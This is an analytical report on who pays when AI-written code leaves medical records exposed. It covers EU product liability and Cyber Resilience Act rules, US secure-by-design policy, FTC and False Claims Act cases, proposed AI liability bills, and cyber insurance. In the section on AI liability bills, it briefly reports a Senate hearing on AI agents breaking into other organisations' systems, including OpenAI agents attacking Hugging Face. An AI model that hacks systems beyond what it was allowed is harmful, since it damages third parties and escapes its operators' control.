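Article 5 of the directive gives the right to compensation only to "any natural person", so the firm and any clinic that is a company can't claim under it. That excludes $1.6 million of the $2 million loss. The remaining $400,000 is the patients' harm, and Article 6 limits their claims to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

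| What happens to a patient | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the patient's record | No, a privacy violation alone doesn't count |
| A fraudster uses the record to take money | No, this is purely financial loss |
| The patient is upset and loses sleep | No, unless it becomes a medically recognized illness |
| The patient develops a certified anxiety disorder | Yes, including therapy and lost income |
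| A violent former partner finds the patient's address and attacks | Yes, if the patient can prove causation |
| The thief deletes the clinic's copy of the record | No, the clinic uses that data professionally |
| The thief deletes an allergy from the record and the patient gets the wrong drug | Yes, for the injury |
| A faulty update wipes family photos from the patient's phone | Yes, unless a free backup exists |

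The exclusion for professional data is broader than the one for property. A laptop that someone uses for both work and family is still covered as property, but a file used for both isn't covered as data.

Consumers can claim under the directive for deleted files, but not for stolen ones. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from data leaks, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) confirms that the directive doesn't protect data against disclosure, copying or unauthorized access. News reports can give a different impression. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, writes that consumers can claim for "Datenverlust", or data loss, which readers could easily take to include theft.

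Suppose ten of the 50,000 patients become ill after strangers learn about their psychiatric treatment, and each loses $6,000 in therapy costs and income. The directive would cover $60,000, or 3% of the total loss. Patients whose records a thief merely copied would have to rely on the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress.

The directive also lets anyone who takes over an injured person's rights bring the claim. A health insurer that paid for a patient's therapy could therefore sue, and it would have more money for lawyers than the patient.

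### When is software defective?

Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety, and the recitals confirm that a vulnerability can make a product defective. A warning isn't enough to make an unsafe product safe, so the firm would gain little from stating in its terms that AI wrote the code and may have made mistakes.

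The European Law Institute notes that claimants can prove a defect from how the software behaves, without examining its code or showing that a safer design existed. This test is easier to meet than the one in many US states. For the clinic app, a patient could show that one test account opens another's record. But the institute warns that errors in software are largely unavoidable, so a court can't treat every harmful bug as a defect. It is still unclear whether courts may weigh the cost of a fix against its benefits.

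A defendant might also argue that a rule that lets strangers read records but not change them threatens privacy and isn't a safety defect. This argument would rely on the institute's reading of "safety", which ties the word to the interests that the directive protects: people, property and the integrity of data. It might work for a leaked list of restaurant bookings, but it seems weak for medical records, since exposing an address or a diagnosis can foreseeably lead to injury or illness.

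### Who has to prove what

Patients have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If patients sued the vendor, that evidence could include the conversation in which the assistant wrote the bad rule. They would need some other national rule to get the vendor's logs if they sued only the firm.

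Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the patient has to show only that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. This could help the patient if the two sides replay the request and get different results.

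Courts also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. This presumption may not help the ten patients much, because an anxiety disorder has many possible causes and isn't a typical result of a bad access rule. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

A patient who wins can recover from several companies. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of a defective component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. Under Article 12, each liable company can owe the full amount. If the firm has no money and the vendor is also liable, the vendor has to pay everything and try to recover some of it from the firm.

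### Which excuses work

Manufacturers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge available. Individual countries may disallow this defense. It should fail for the clinic app anyway, because security experts have known about broken access control for decades. The maker of an ordinary product can also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, but a software maker cannot use that argument while it can still send out updates. It can therefore be liable for failing to fix a vulnerability discovered after the sale.

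Under Article 13, a software maker remains fully liable even when a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals mention someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The clinic firm is also a third party to the vendor, so if the vendor is liable to a patient, it can't reduce the damages it owes because the firm never tested the app. Only the patient's own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, can reduce them.

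Article 15 bars any contract term or national law from limiting liability to an injured person. The vendor therefore can't enforce its $2,400 cap against patients. The firm isn't an injured person, so if it compensates a patient and then seeks a contribution from the vendor, national law decides whether the cap applies, and it may well apply.

Patients have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

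### Is the vendor liable for code its assistant wrote?

The directive doesn't mention AI-written code, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A claimant could argue that the assistant itself is a defective product, since the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The vendor could reply that it provides a coding service, and the directive doesn't cover services as such.

The European Law Institute suggests asking who decides to use the software for a task, who controls when it runs, who enters the input and who checks the output. It compares driving your own car with taking a taxi. A programmer who types a request and reads the answer is like the driver, so the assistant is a product rather than a service. In a footnote, the professors imagine someone asking an AI to write firmware (the software inside a device) that then damages the hardware. They give this as a possible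 case of compensable damage, and it seems to be the closest legal scholars have come to answering the question.

The comparison is harder to apply to an agent that plans, writes and publishes an app overnight. The customer types one request, the agent decides nearly everything else, and perhaps nobody checks the output. The vendor could claim that it provides a service, like the taxi company, but it might still be liable. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's top court applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own use in treatment. The institute thinks similar reasoning could apply to a company that provides a service with software it developed itself, but concedes that the court may not extend the ruling that far.

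Even if the assistant is a product, a patient has to show that it is defective. The vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect flawless code, since even the best models fail many security tests. The patient could answer that the public is entitled to expect an app builder to check who can read medical records. Causation may also be difficult to show, because the firm chose to publish the code. But nobody at the firm had read the access rule, so it's odd to call publishing the code a decision about that rule.

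Patients could argue instead that the generated code is a component of the clinic app. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product. This would help the patients because they could point to one bad rule, however often the assistant gets rules right. But they would have to show that the vendor manufactured the rule. The vendor would say that the firm made it with the vendor's tool, just as a carpenter, not the saw company, makes a table. That argument is strong when a programmer edits each suggestion, but weak when a platform turns a paragraph of English into a running app.

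The maker of a component also has a defense if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. Vendors would surely argue that their customers' prompts were such instructions. But in most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found, the code lacked a safeguard that the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it's hard to describe leaving something out of a prompt as an instruction.

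The vendor's best reply is that code is only information. Under the recitals, product liability shouldn't apply to the content of digital files or "the mere source code of software". The vendor could argue that it delivered text, which became software only when the firm ran it. It could also cite *Krone* (2021), in which the EU's top court refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper.

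The institute would limit that exclusion to information that a system merely displays. Its example is a home remedy that tells people to leave a horseradish poultice on their skin for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If a person posts the remedy with that error and a platform's AI displays it unchanged, the exclusion applies. If the AI writes the remedy itself, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the system's own function caused the injury. By that logic, the exclusion wouldn't cover an access rule that an AI assistant writes.

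The professors don't apply the horseradish example to code, and "mere source code" could mean only code that nobody has run. A claim over the assistant itself largely avoids this question, because the assistant is clearly running software, whatever it produces. That is the patients' best claim, but they would still need to show one of the few kinds of injury the directive covers.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

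Product liability compensates people after they are hurt, while the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements that software must meet before it is sold. NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024) explains that, because the act is a regulation, it applies directly in every EU country without each having to pass its own version.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, the products manufacturers sell must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, a secure default configuration and suitable controls against unauthorized access. Manufacturers can agree on less secure defaults only with a business customer buying a tailor-made product. They must also assess the risks, document the product's security and fix vulnerabilities after the sale.

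Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes Ron Elemans, a developer who objects to having to provide free security updates for at least five years. He says the period for a version restarts whenever someone buys it. The Act allows a shorter period for products that people will use for less than five years. For a tiny firm that builds an app in a week, five years of support could easily cost more than building the app.

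The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the timetable. After learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

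Breaking the main security or reporting duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Very small companies such as the clinic firm can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for other violations. The Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

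Whether the clinic app has to comply depends on how the firm delivers it. The Act covers an app that patients install on their phones and the database the firm built for it. But it generally excludes websites that aren't part of such a product, so a browser-only version probably wouldn't be covered. This is a large gap because many vibe-coded apps are websites.

The duties for covered software are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Kemper's *Bad vibes for vibe coding?* and Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe coding* discuss whether the Cyber Resilience Act can accommodate code that nobody has reviewed. The Act doesn't ban such code, but a founder who can't read the code will struggle to produce an honest risk assessment, even if an assistant drafts the paperwork.

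A coding assistant that customers install is itself a product under the Act, so its vendor has to secure it. The requirements don't clearly extend to the security of the code the assistant writes for others. The maker of the finished app has to answer for that code's security.

A violation of the Act can also help an injured patient's claim. If the app breaks a mandatory security requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, the court presumes a defect under Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive. A phone app that lets patients read one another's records would probably trigger this presumption. Patients can't rely on it immediately, because the Act's main requirements take effect a year after the new liability rules. Even a clear violation doesn't expand the kinds of damage the directive covers, so a patient whose record was only copied would still get nothing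 under it.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Germany finished its new product liability law before the December 9 deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that parliament passed it on October 8 and that it was published on October 27. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on October 23, but no government bill had followed by December 4.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, patients there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who suffers a loss because of the delay may have a claim against the state. A software maker that sells across Europe gains little from one country's delay.

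The directive adds very little liability for data leaks, the most likely result of bad security in most small apps. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code and plans to start testing a first app with other users in mid-December, argues that the new liability matters more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act does. That may be true for an app that can injure someone or delete their files.

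A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It could have helped with losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, where national law already allowed claims for them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The clinic's patients probably lost little from the withdrawal, because the proposal's strongest disclosure rules were for high-risk AI systems, and a general coding assistant isn't normally one.

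The European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want a new liability act, while the center-right considers the AI Act sufficient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The Product Liability Directive already covers such damage when software causes it. A new act would help the clinic's patients more if it also covered data leaks.

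The United Kingdom doesn't have to adopt the new directive because it has left the EU. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the 1985 directive and defines products as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI. Britain's ban on default passwords applies to connected devices and wouldn't help the clinic's patients. British companies that sell software in the EU must still follow EU rules.

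## How far have governments pushed software makers toward secure defaults?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make secure defaults a legal duty from December 2027. The United States has no equivalent law. Since 2023 its government has asked companies for secure defaults, used its own purchasing to encourage them and occasionally penalized companies for insecure ones, though it has dropped some of that pressure. Officials designed few of these measures with coding assistants in mind.

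### The plan to shift liability

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed holding software companies liable for insecure products. NCJA, a criminal justice association, quotes its aim to "shift the liability onto those entities that fail to take reasonable precautions". The strategy wanted a law that would stop software makers from escaping liability by contract and set higher standards for high-risk software. It also proposed a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability if they could show they had followed a stated set of practices. Morrison Foerster's *The Biden Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift* explains that those practices would come from the Secure Software Development Framework, written by the US standards agency NIST.

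Such a law could have removed the clinic firm's $2,400 cap, but Congress never passed one. The strategy gave few details, and the Office of the National Cyber Director planned to start with a legal symposium on how software liability might work.

### The pledge

In May 2024 CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, introduced a voluntary pledge for software makers. According to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge*, it has seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second login step), an end to default passwords and a reduction in entire classes of vulnerability. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267 companies, among them Amazon Web Services and Cisco.

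Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a year of good-faith effort toward its goals. By its own terms, the pledge isn't legally binding, and a company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried.

Halfway through the pledge's first year, CISA's Jack Cable said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it had "exceeded expectations". Cable helped run the program, so this isn't independent evidence. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to companies' own accounts, including a Microsoft notice about enabling multi-factor authentication by October 15, 2024. Such changes probably protect many people. But nobody seems to have compared signers with similar companies that didn't sign, and companies that already cared about security were surely the most likely to sign.

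A vendor can keep the pledge while its coding assistant writes insecure code, because the goals cover the signer's own products. Amazon, for example, could remove every SQL injection flaw from its own software while its assistant wrote new ones into customers' apps. It is less clear whether the pledge covers apps that a platform both builds and hosts, since the finished app is arguably part of what the platform sells.

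The Trump administration used a similar method for AI in September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits", and that Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

There is little government guidance on AI-written code, and most of it addresses the people who use that code. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies published joint guidelines for building AI systems. They recommend default settings that are secure against common threats, and a publishing screen that defaults to "Anyone with the link" seems to conflict with that. But the guidelines cover the security of the AI system itself, not the programs it writes.

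NIST's 2024 supplement on AI treats human-written and AI-generated code alike because it assumes that developers check all code before using it, which is not true of the clinic firm.

### What federal suppliers had to sign

Federal purchasing had more force than the pledge, because companies had to sign a statement about their security to sell software to the government. In September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to collect these statements from suppliers. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that a standard form was approved in March 2024.

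The form could cover AI-written code through the supplier that shipped it. Suppliers had to confirm, among other things, that they used automated tools or a similar process to check for vulnerabilities, and there was no exception for AI-written code. A supplier that shipped an AI assistant's output without any such check couldn't honestly sign. The assistant's vendor would have to sign only for its own product.

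The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the attestation form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, OMB canceled the government-wide requirement, complaining of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that each agency can now decide whether to use the form. That still appears to be the policy in December 2026.

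In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, the head of the software security industry group SAFECode, writes that the form wasn't especially burdensome. He says a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet NIST's whole framework, and SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only part of that framework. This is a good response to OMB's criticism that the form was "burdensome", but a weaker one to "unproven". If mature companies could sign without changing anything, the form mattered mainly for less mature companies, and a signature alone is weak evidence of what they did.

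### FTC cases about bad defaults

The FTC has acted against insecure defaults. ASUS sold home routers that let owners reach a storage drive over the internet. According to the FTC, the routers came with "admin" as both username and password, and the default setup of one sharing feature opened the drive to anyone online. In 2014 hackers used widely available tools to get into the drives of more than 12,900 people. ASUS settled in 2016 and agreed to 20 years of outside security audits.

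The FTC sued D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, in 2017 over security flaws that included camera software with "guest" built in as both username and password. A federal judge dismissed the charge of unfair practices because the FTC hadn't identified anyone harmed by the flaws, but let some charges of deceptive advertising continue. D-Link settled in 2019. It agreed to a software security program and ten years of outside assessments, but paid no money.

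ASUS' open drive closely resembles an app builder's default of publishing projects to anyone with the link. The FTC could bring nearly the same case against the app builder's vendor, especially if the vendor had advertised its apps as secure. After D-Link, the FTC would have a stronger case if someone's data had already leaked.

The clinic's access rule is harder to fit into this theory because it isn't a setting that the vendor chose for everyone. The FTC would have to argue that selling an app builder without a test for such rules is itself unfair, and it may not want to make that argument. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Its theory was that the company gave users the means to deceive. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

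### Suppliers that misstate their security

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share.

The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a case against a company that sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina knowingly neglected security when it designed the machines' software, gave its security staff too few resources and falsely stated that the software followed recognized standards, including NIST's. Illumina agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million, with no finding of liability. Of that, $1.9 million went to Erica Lenore, a former director at the company who had brought the suit.

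The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention anyone exploiting the flaws. Illumina still paid nearly twice the $5.1 million that three states obtained from Illuminate, the school software company, after someone stole students' data. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* describes the case as one of a series, so such cases are probably the strongest pressure that US suppliers face over flaws nobody has exploited yet.

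The Act could apply to AI-written code in two ways. A vendor might tell an agency that its assistant writes code to a named standard while knowing that it often doesn't. Or a supplier might promise reviewed code and deliver the assistant's output without reviewing it. An engineer who knew that nobody had reviewed the code would have a large financial incentive to report the supplier.

The government has much less basis for a case under the Act against a vendor that sells its assistant "as is". With the compulsory form canceled, suppliers may also make fewer statements that could turn out to be false. The Act doesn't cover the clinic firm at all if it sells only to private clinics and takes no federal money.

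### Would the AI liability bills cover a bad access rule?

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) but hasn't become law.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would probably cover the clinic's flaw, at least for the patients. It counts financial injury and serious emotional distress as harm, so the economic loss rule would not block the patients' claims. Developers of AI systems would be liable for careless design, and strictly liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. "Design" includes choosing training data, training and testing, so patients could challenge the way a model learned to code. They would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as an automatic test with two accounts. The vendor would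 argue that the clinic app, not the assistant, caused the harm.

The bill would also hold a company that merely uses an AI system liable only if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. If the company did neither, and the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the company from the case. The five-person firm could then leave the patients' federal suit, although the patients could still sue it under state law.

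However, the definition of an AI system is very broad. It covers software that facilitates decisions or actions using "algorithmic or computational methods", including static ones. An ordinary booking app might qualify, which would make the firm a developer too.

The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. A $2,400 cap on a total loss of $2 million seems likely to count as unreasonable. But the bill lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, not companies, even though another section refers to "harm to business". The firm might have to pursue its $1.1 million under state law, where the economic loss rule would still apply even though the cap would not.

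Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a later proposal with nearly identical liability rules. The proposal appears to be Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, one of two that Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* covers. The clinic's patients would have much the same case under it as under the earlier bill.

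On September 30, 2026, Hawley led a Senate hearing on AI agents that break into other people's systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he summed up the principle behind the senators' push as "if you break it, you pay for it". By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

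The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to set reasonable safeguards against hacking even though they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The current law is a poor fit for such cases because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

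An ordinary vulnerability in generated code almost certainly falls outside this bill. The clinic firm's assistant wrote a bad rule, but it didn't enter anyone's system without permission. The bill would matter to a coding vendor if its agent found and used a stranger's database password while building an app.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from their agents. The clinic's patients are third parties, but they would still need a court to accept that an agent causes harm when it writes a rule that a thief exploits months later.

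### Proposals to override state law

Patients who sue a vendor in the United States rely mostly on state law, so a federal law that overrides state law could weaken their claims even if it never mentions software security.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. PYMNTS notes that the freeze would have barred "legal impediments" to AI, including rules on liability. That could have put California's section 1714.46 at risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

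Senator Cynthia Lummis's narrower proposal would give developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their AI, but only if the developers publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. The clinic firm's founders don't need a license to make a booking app, so the vendor probably couldn't use this immunity against claims by patients.

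Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its main subjects as transparency, audits and federal preemption (overriding state law). An audit might lead a model developer to find recurring flaws in the code its model writes, but it wouldn't compensate anyone whose records leaked. The AI LEAD Act is better for patients on preemption, because it overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states adopt stronger protections.

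The second proposal Manatt covers is the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. In it, the White House asks Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A coding vendor would surely argue that a data thief is such a third party. The patients could answer that the thief attacked the app and never touched the model.

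Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. That preference is hard to reconcile with broad preemption of state law, which supplies most of the grounds for those lawsuits.

### Industry's objections

Cost is the most common objection. Morrison Foerster's note on the 2023 strategy warned that companies with few resources may stop innovating if they face potentially massive liability. The strategy proposed liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, and it acknowledged that even the best security programs can't prevent every vulnerability. That limit helps careful small companies, but strict liability under the AI LEAD Act applies even to a developer that "exercised all possible care".

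Software makers also object to paying for their customers' mistakes. Alston & Bird (2023) found it unclear what companies would owe when users cause a security problem, and noted that companies can't control everything users do. Replit and Lovable have replied similarly. These objections are fairer when the problem is a setting the customer changed than when it is a rule the customer couldn't read.

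Liability might also make companies more secretive. Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint said that the threat of liability "will always discourage transparency" (Reed, 2023). A vendor that studies how often its assistant writes bad access rules creates evidence for the people who sue it. Reformers can answer that the law could require disclosure, as Europe's reporting deadlines already do for exploited vulnerabilities.

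The 2023 strategy said, as the critics do, that open-source developers shouldn't be held responsible for components that companies build into commercial products. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption, and its definition of a developer includes people who build AI for personal use. Someone who gives away a small coding model could therefore face the same claims as a large vendor, which seems like a flaw in the bill.

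At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried more about China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this concern by requiring foreign developers, before they offer their AI in the United States, to appoint a US agent who can receive lawsuits. That wouldn't stop someone from downloading a foreign model and running it on their own computer.

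Unclear standards may be the hardest objection to answer for coding assistants. NIST's framework describes how an organization should develop software, so a court can ask whether the organization followed it. But it doesn't specify how often an assistant may write a bad access rule, or which checks an app builder must run before it publishes a user's app. Until such a standard exists, a vendor can't know in advance what reasonable care requires, and an injured patient can't easily prove that the vendor fell short.

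## Which insurance pays, and do insurers make code safer?

An insurer can refuse to cover the clinic app until somebody has tested it, even if Congress hasn't set a standard. But it has a reason to do that only if it expects to pay for a breach, and several policies could apply.

### The clinic breach, policy by policy

| Policy | What it could pay | Where a dispute would start |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's cyber policy | $600,000 for investigation and notification, up to $400,000 for patients' claims, perhaps the $200,000 fine | What the firm told the insurer about its security |
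| The firm's technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) policy, for customers' claims that its product failed them | Up to $500,000 for the clinics' claims | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| The firm's general liability policy | Usually nothing, possibly lawyers for the patients' suits | Whether the policy excludes data breaches |
| The firm's directors' and officers' (D&O) policy | Legal costs if investors sue the founders | Whether the claim is really about privacy, which many of these policies exclude |
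| The vendor's own insurance | Whatever the vendor turns out to owe | Whether it owes anything |

The firm would probably bear the $300,000 in lost business itself. Cyber policies usually cover income lost while a company's systems are down, and the booking app never went down.

Insurers often sell cyber and tech E&O cover to software firms as a package with one shared limit. If the clinic firm's limit is $1 million, the insurer pays only $1 million of the $2 million loss, although the two policies could cover $1.7 million of it. The firm pays the remaining $1 million. For a company this small, the limit may matter more than any of the policy's terms about AI.

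The first argument would probably be about the application form. In 2013 Cottage Health, a California hospital group, left the records of about 32,500 patients open to the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.1 million settlement and sued to get the money back, arguing that Cottage hadn't kept up the security practices described in its application. A judge dismissed the suit in 2015 without deciding who was right, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first. The clinic firm would face the same argument if it had ticked a box saying that it tests its software before release.

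General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, but also covers some privacy violations. In *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* (2016), a federal appeals court made an insurer defend a company that had left medical records where patients could find them with a web search. The clinic case is very similar. But many general liability policies now exclude data breaches, so the firm shouldn't rely on this coverage.

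The vendor's insurance matters only if someone wins a claim against the vendor. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that lawsuits over AI are increasing and that some AI companies can't buy enough insurance to cover them. According to EconoFact, some have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A large vendor could pay the clinic patients' $400,000 out of cash, but a small app-building company couldn't pay hundreds of such claims.

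### Most insurers haven't taken a position on AI

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organization, published a study of AI insurance in September 2026. They used policy forms filed with state regulators, databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records, and state laws (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). They sorted insurers into three groups.

- Some exclude AI losses. Berkley, for example, has filed an exclusion for almost anything to do with AI.
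- Some cover named AI losses. They include Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and specialists such as Armilla and AIUC.
- The largest group neither covers nor excludes AI by name.

RAND identified the silent group by elimination, and one insurer can be in different groups for different kinds of policy.

The third group may have to pay for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent AI exposure. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC sells AI-specific insurance, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

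A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't obviously bad for the customer. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that existing liability policies already cover AI liability and that worries about insurability are overstated. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) presents the opposite view, citing a report that standard policies leave out AI problems such as hallucination and bias. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced that report with MIT and Testudo, another seller of AI policies. For a data breach, Abraham and Sharkey seem closer to the truth, because a cyber policy typically applies when an outsider gets at private data, regardless of who wrote the code.

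RAND's counts help explain why insurers are unsure what to charge. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 were about misinformation and deepfakes. That leaves 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents for everything else, and security vulnerabilities are just one of six root causes RAND names. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI barely appear in these data.

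The counts probably miss breaches like the clinic's, because a company whose database leaks will report a data breach, and perhaps nobody will ask whether AI wrote the access rule. The insurer Allianz is similarly worried that confirmed AI claims understate its industry's true exposure, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*.

### Does the breach "arise out of" AI?

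Insurance policies with no wording on AI are becoming less common. In *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, Phillips (2026) writes that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though some haven't used them yet. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

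The best-known exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three optional ones, available since January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes some privacy violations) arising out of generative AI.
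- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a learning system or model that can create content and lists "code" among its examples, so it was written at least partly with coding assistants in mind. But these forms modify general liability policies, which mostly don't pay for data breaches, and they don't change the clinic firm's cyber policy. They would matter to the patient whose violent former partner finds her address in the stolen table, because general liability insurance covers her kind of injury.

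Berkley's exclusion could cost the firm much more. Berkley wrote it for D&O, errors-and-omissions (E&O) and fiduciary policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It could therefore remove the tech E&O cover for the clinics' $500,000. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". The definition of AI that Jones Day (2026) quotes is almost the same as the one in California's section 1714.46, and a coding assistant plainly fits it.

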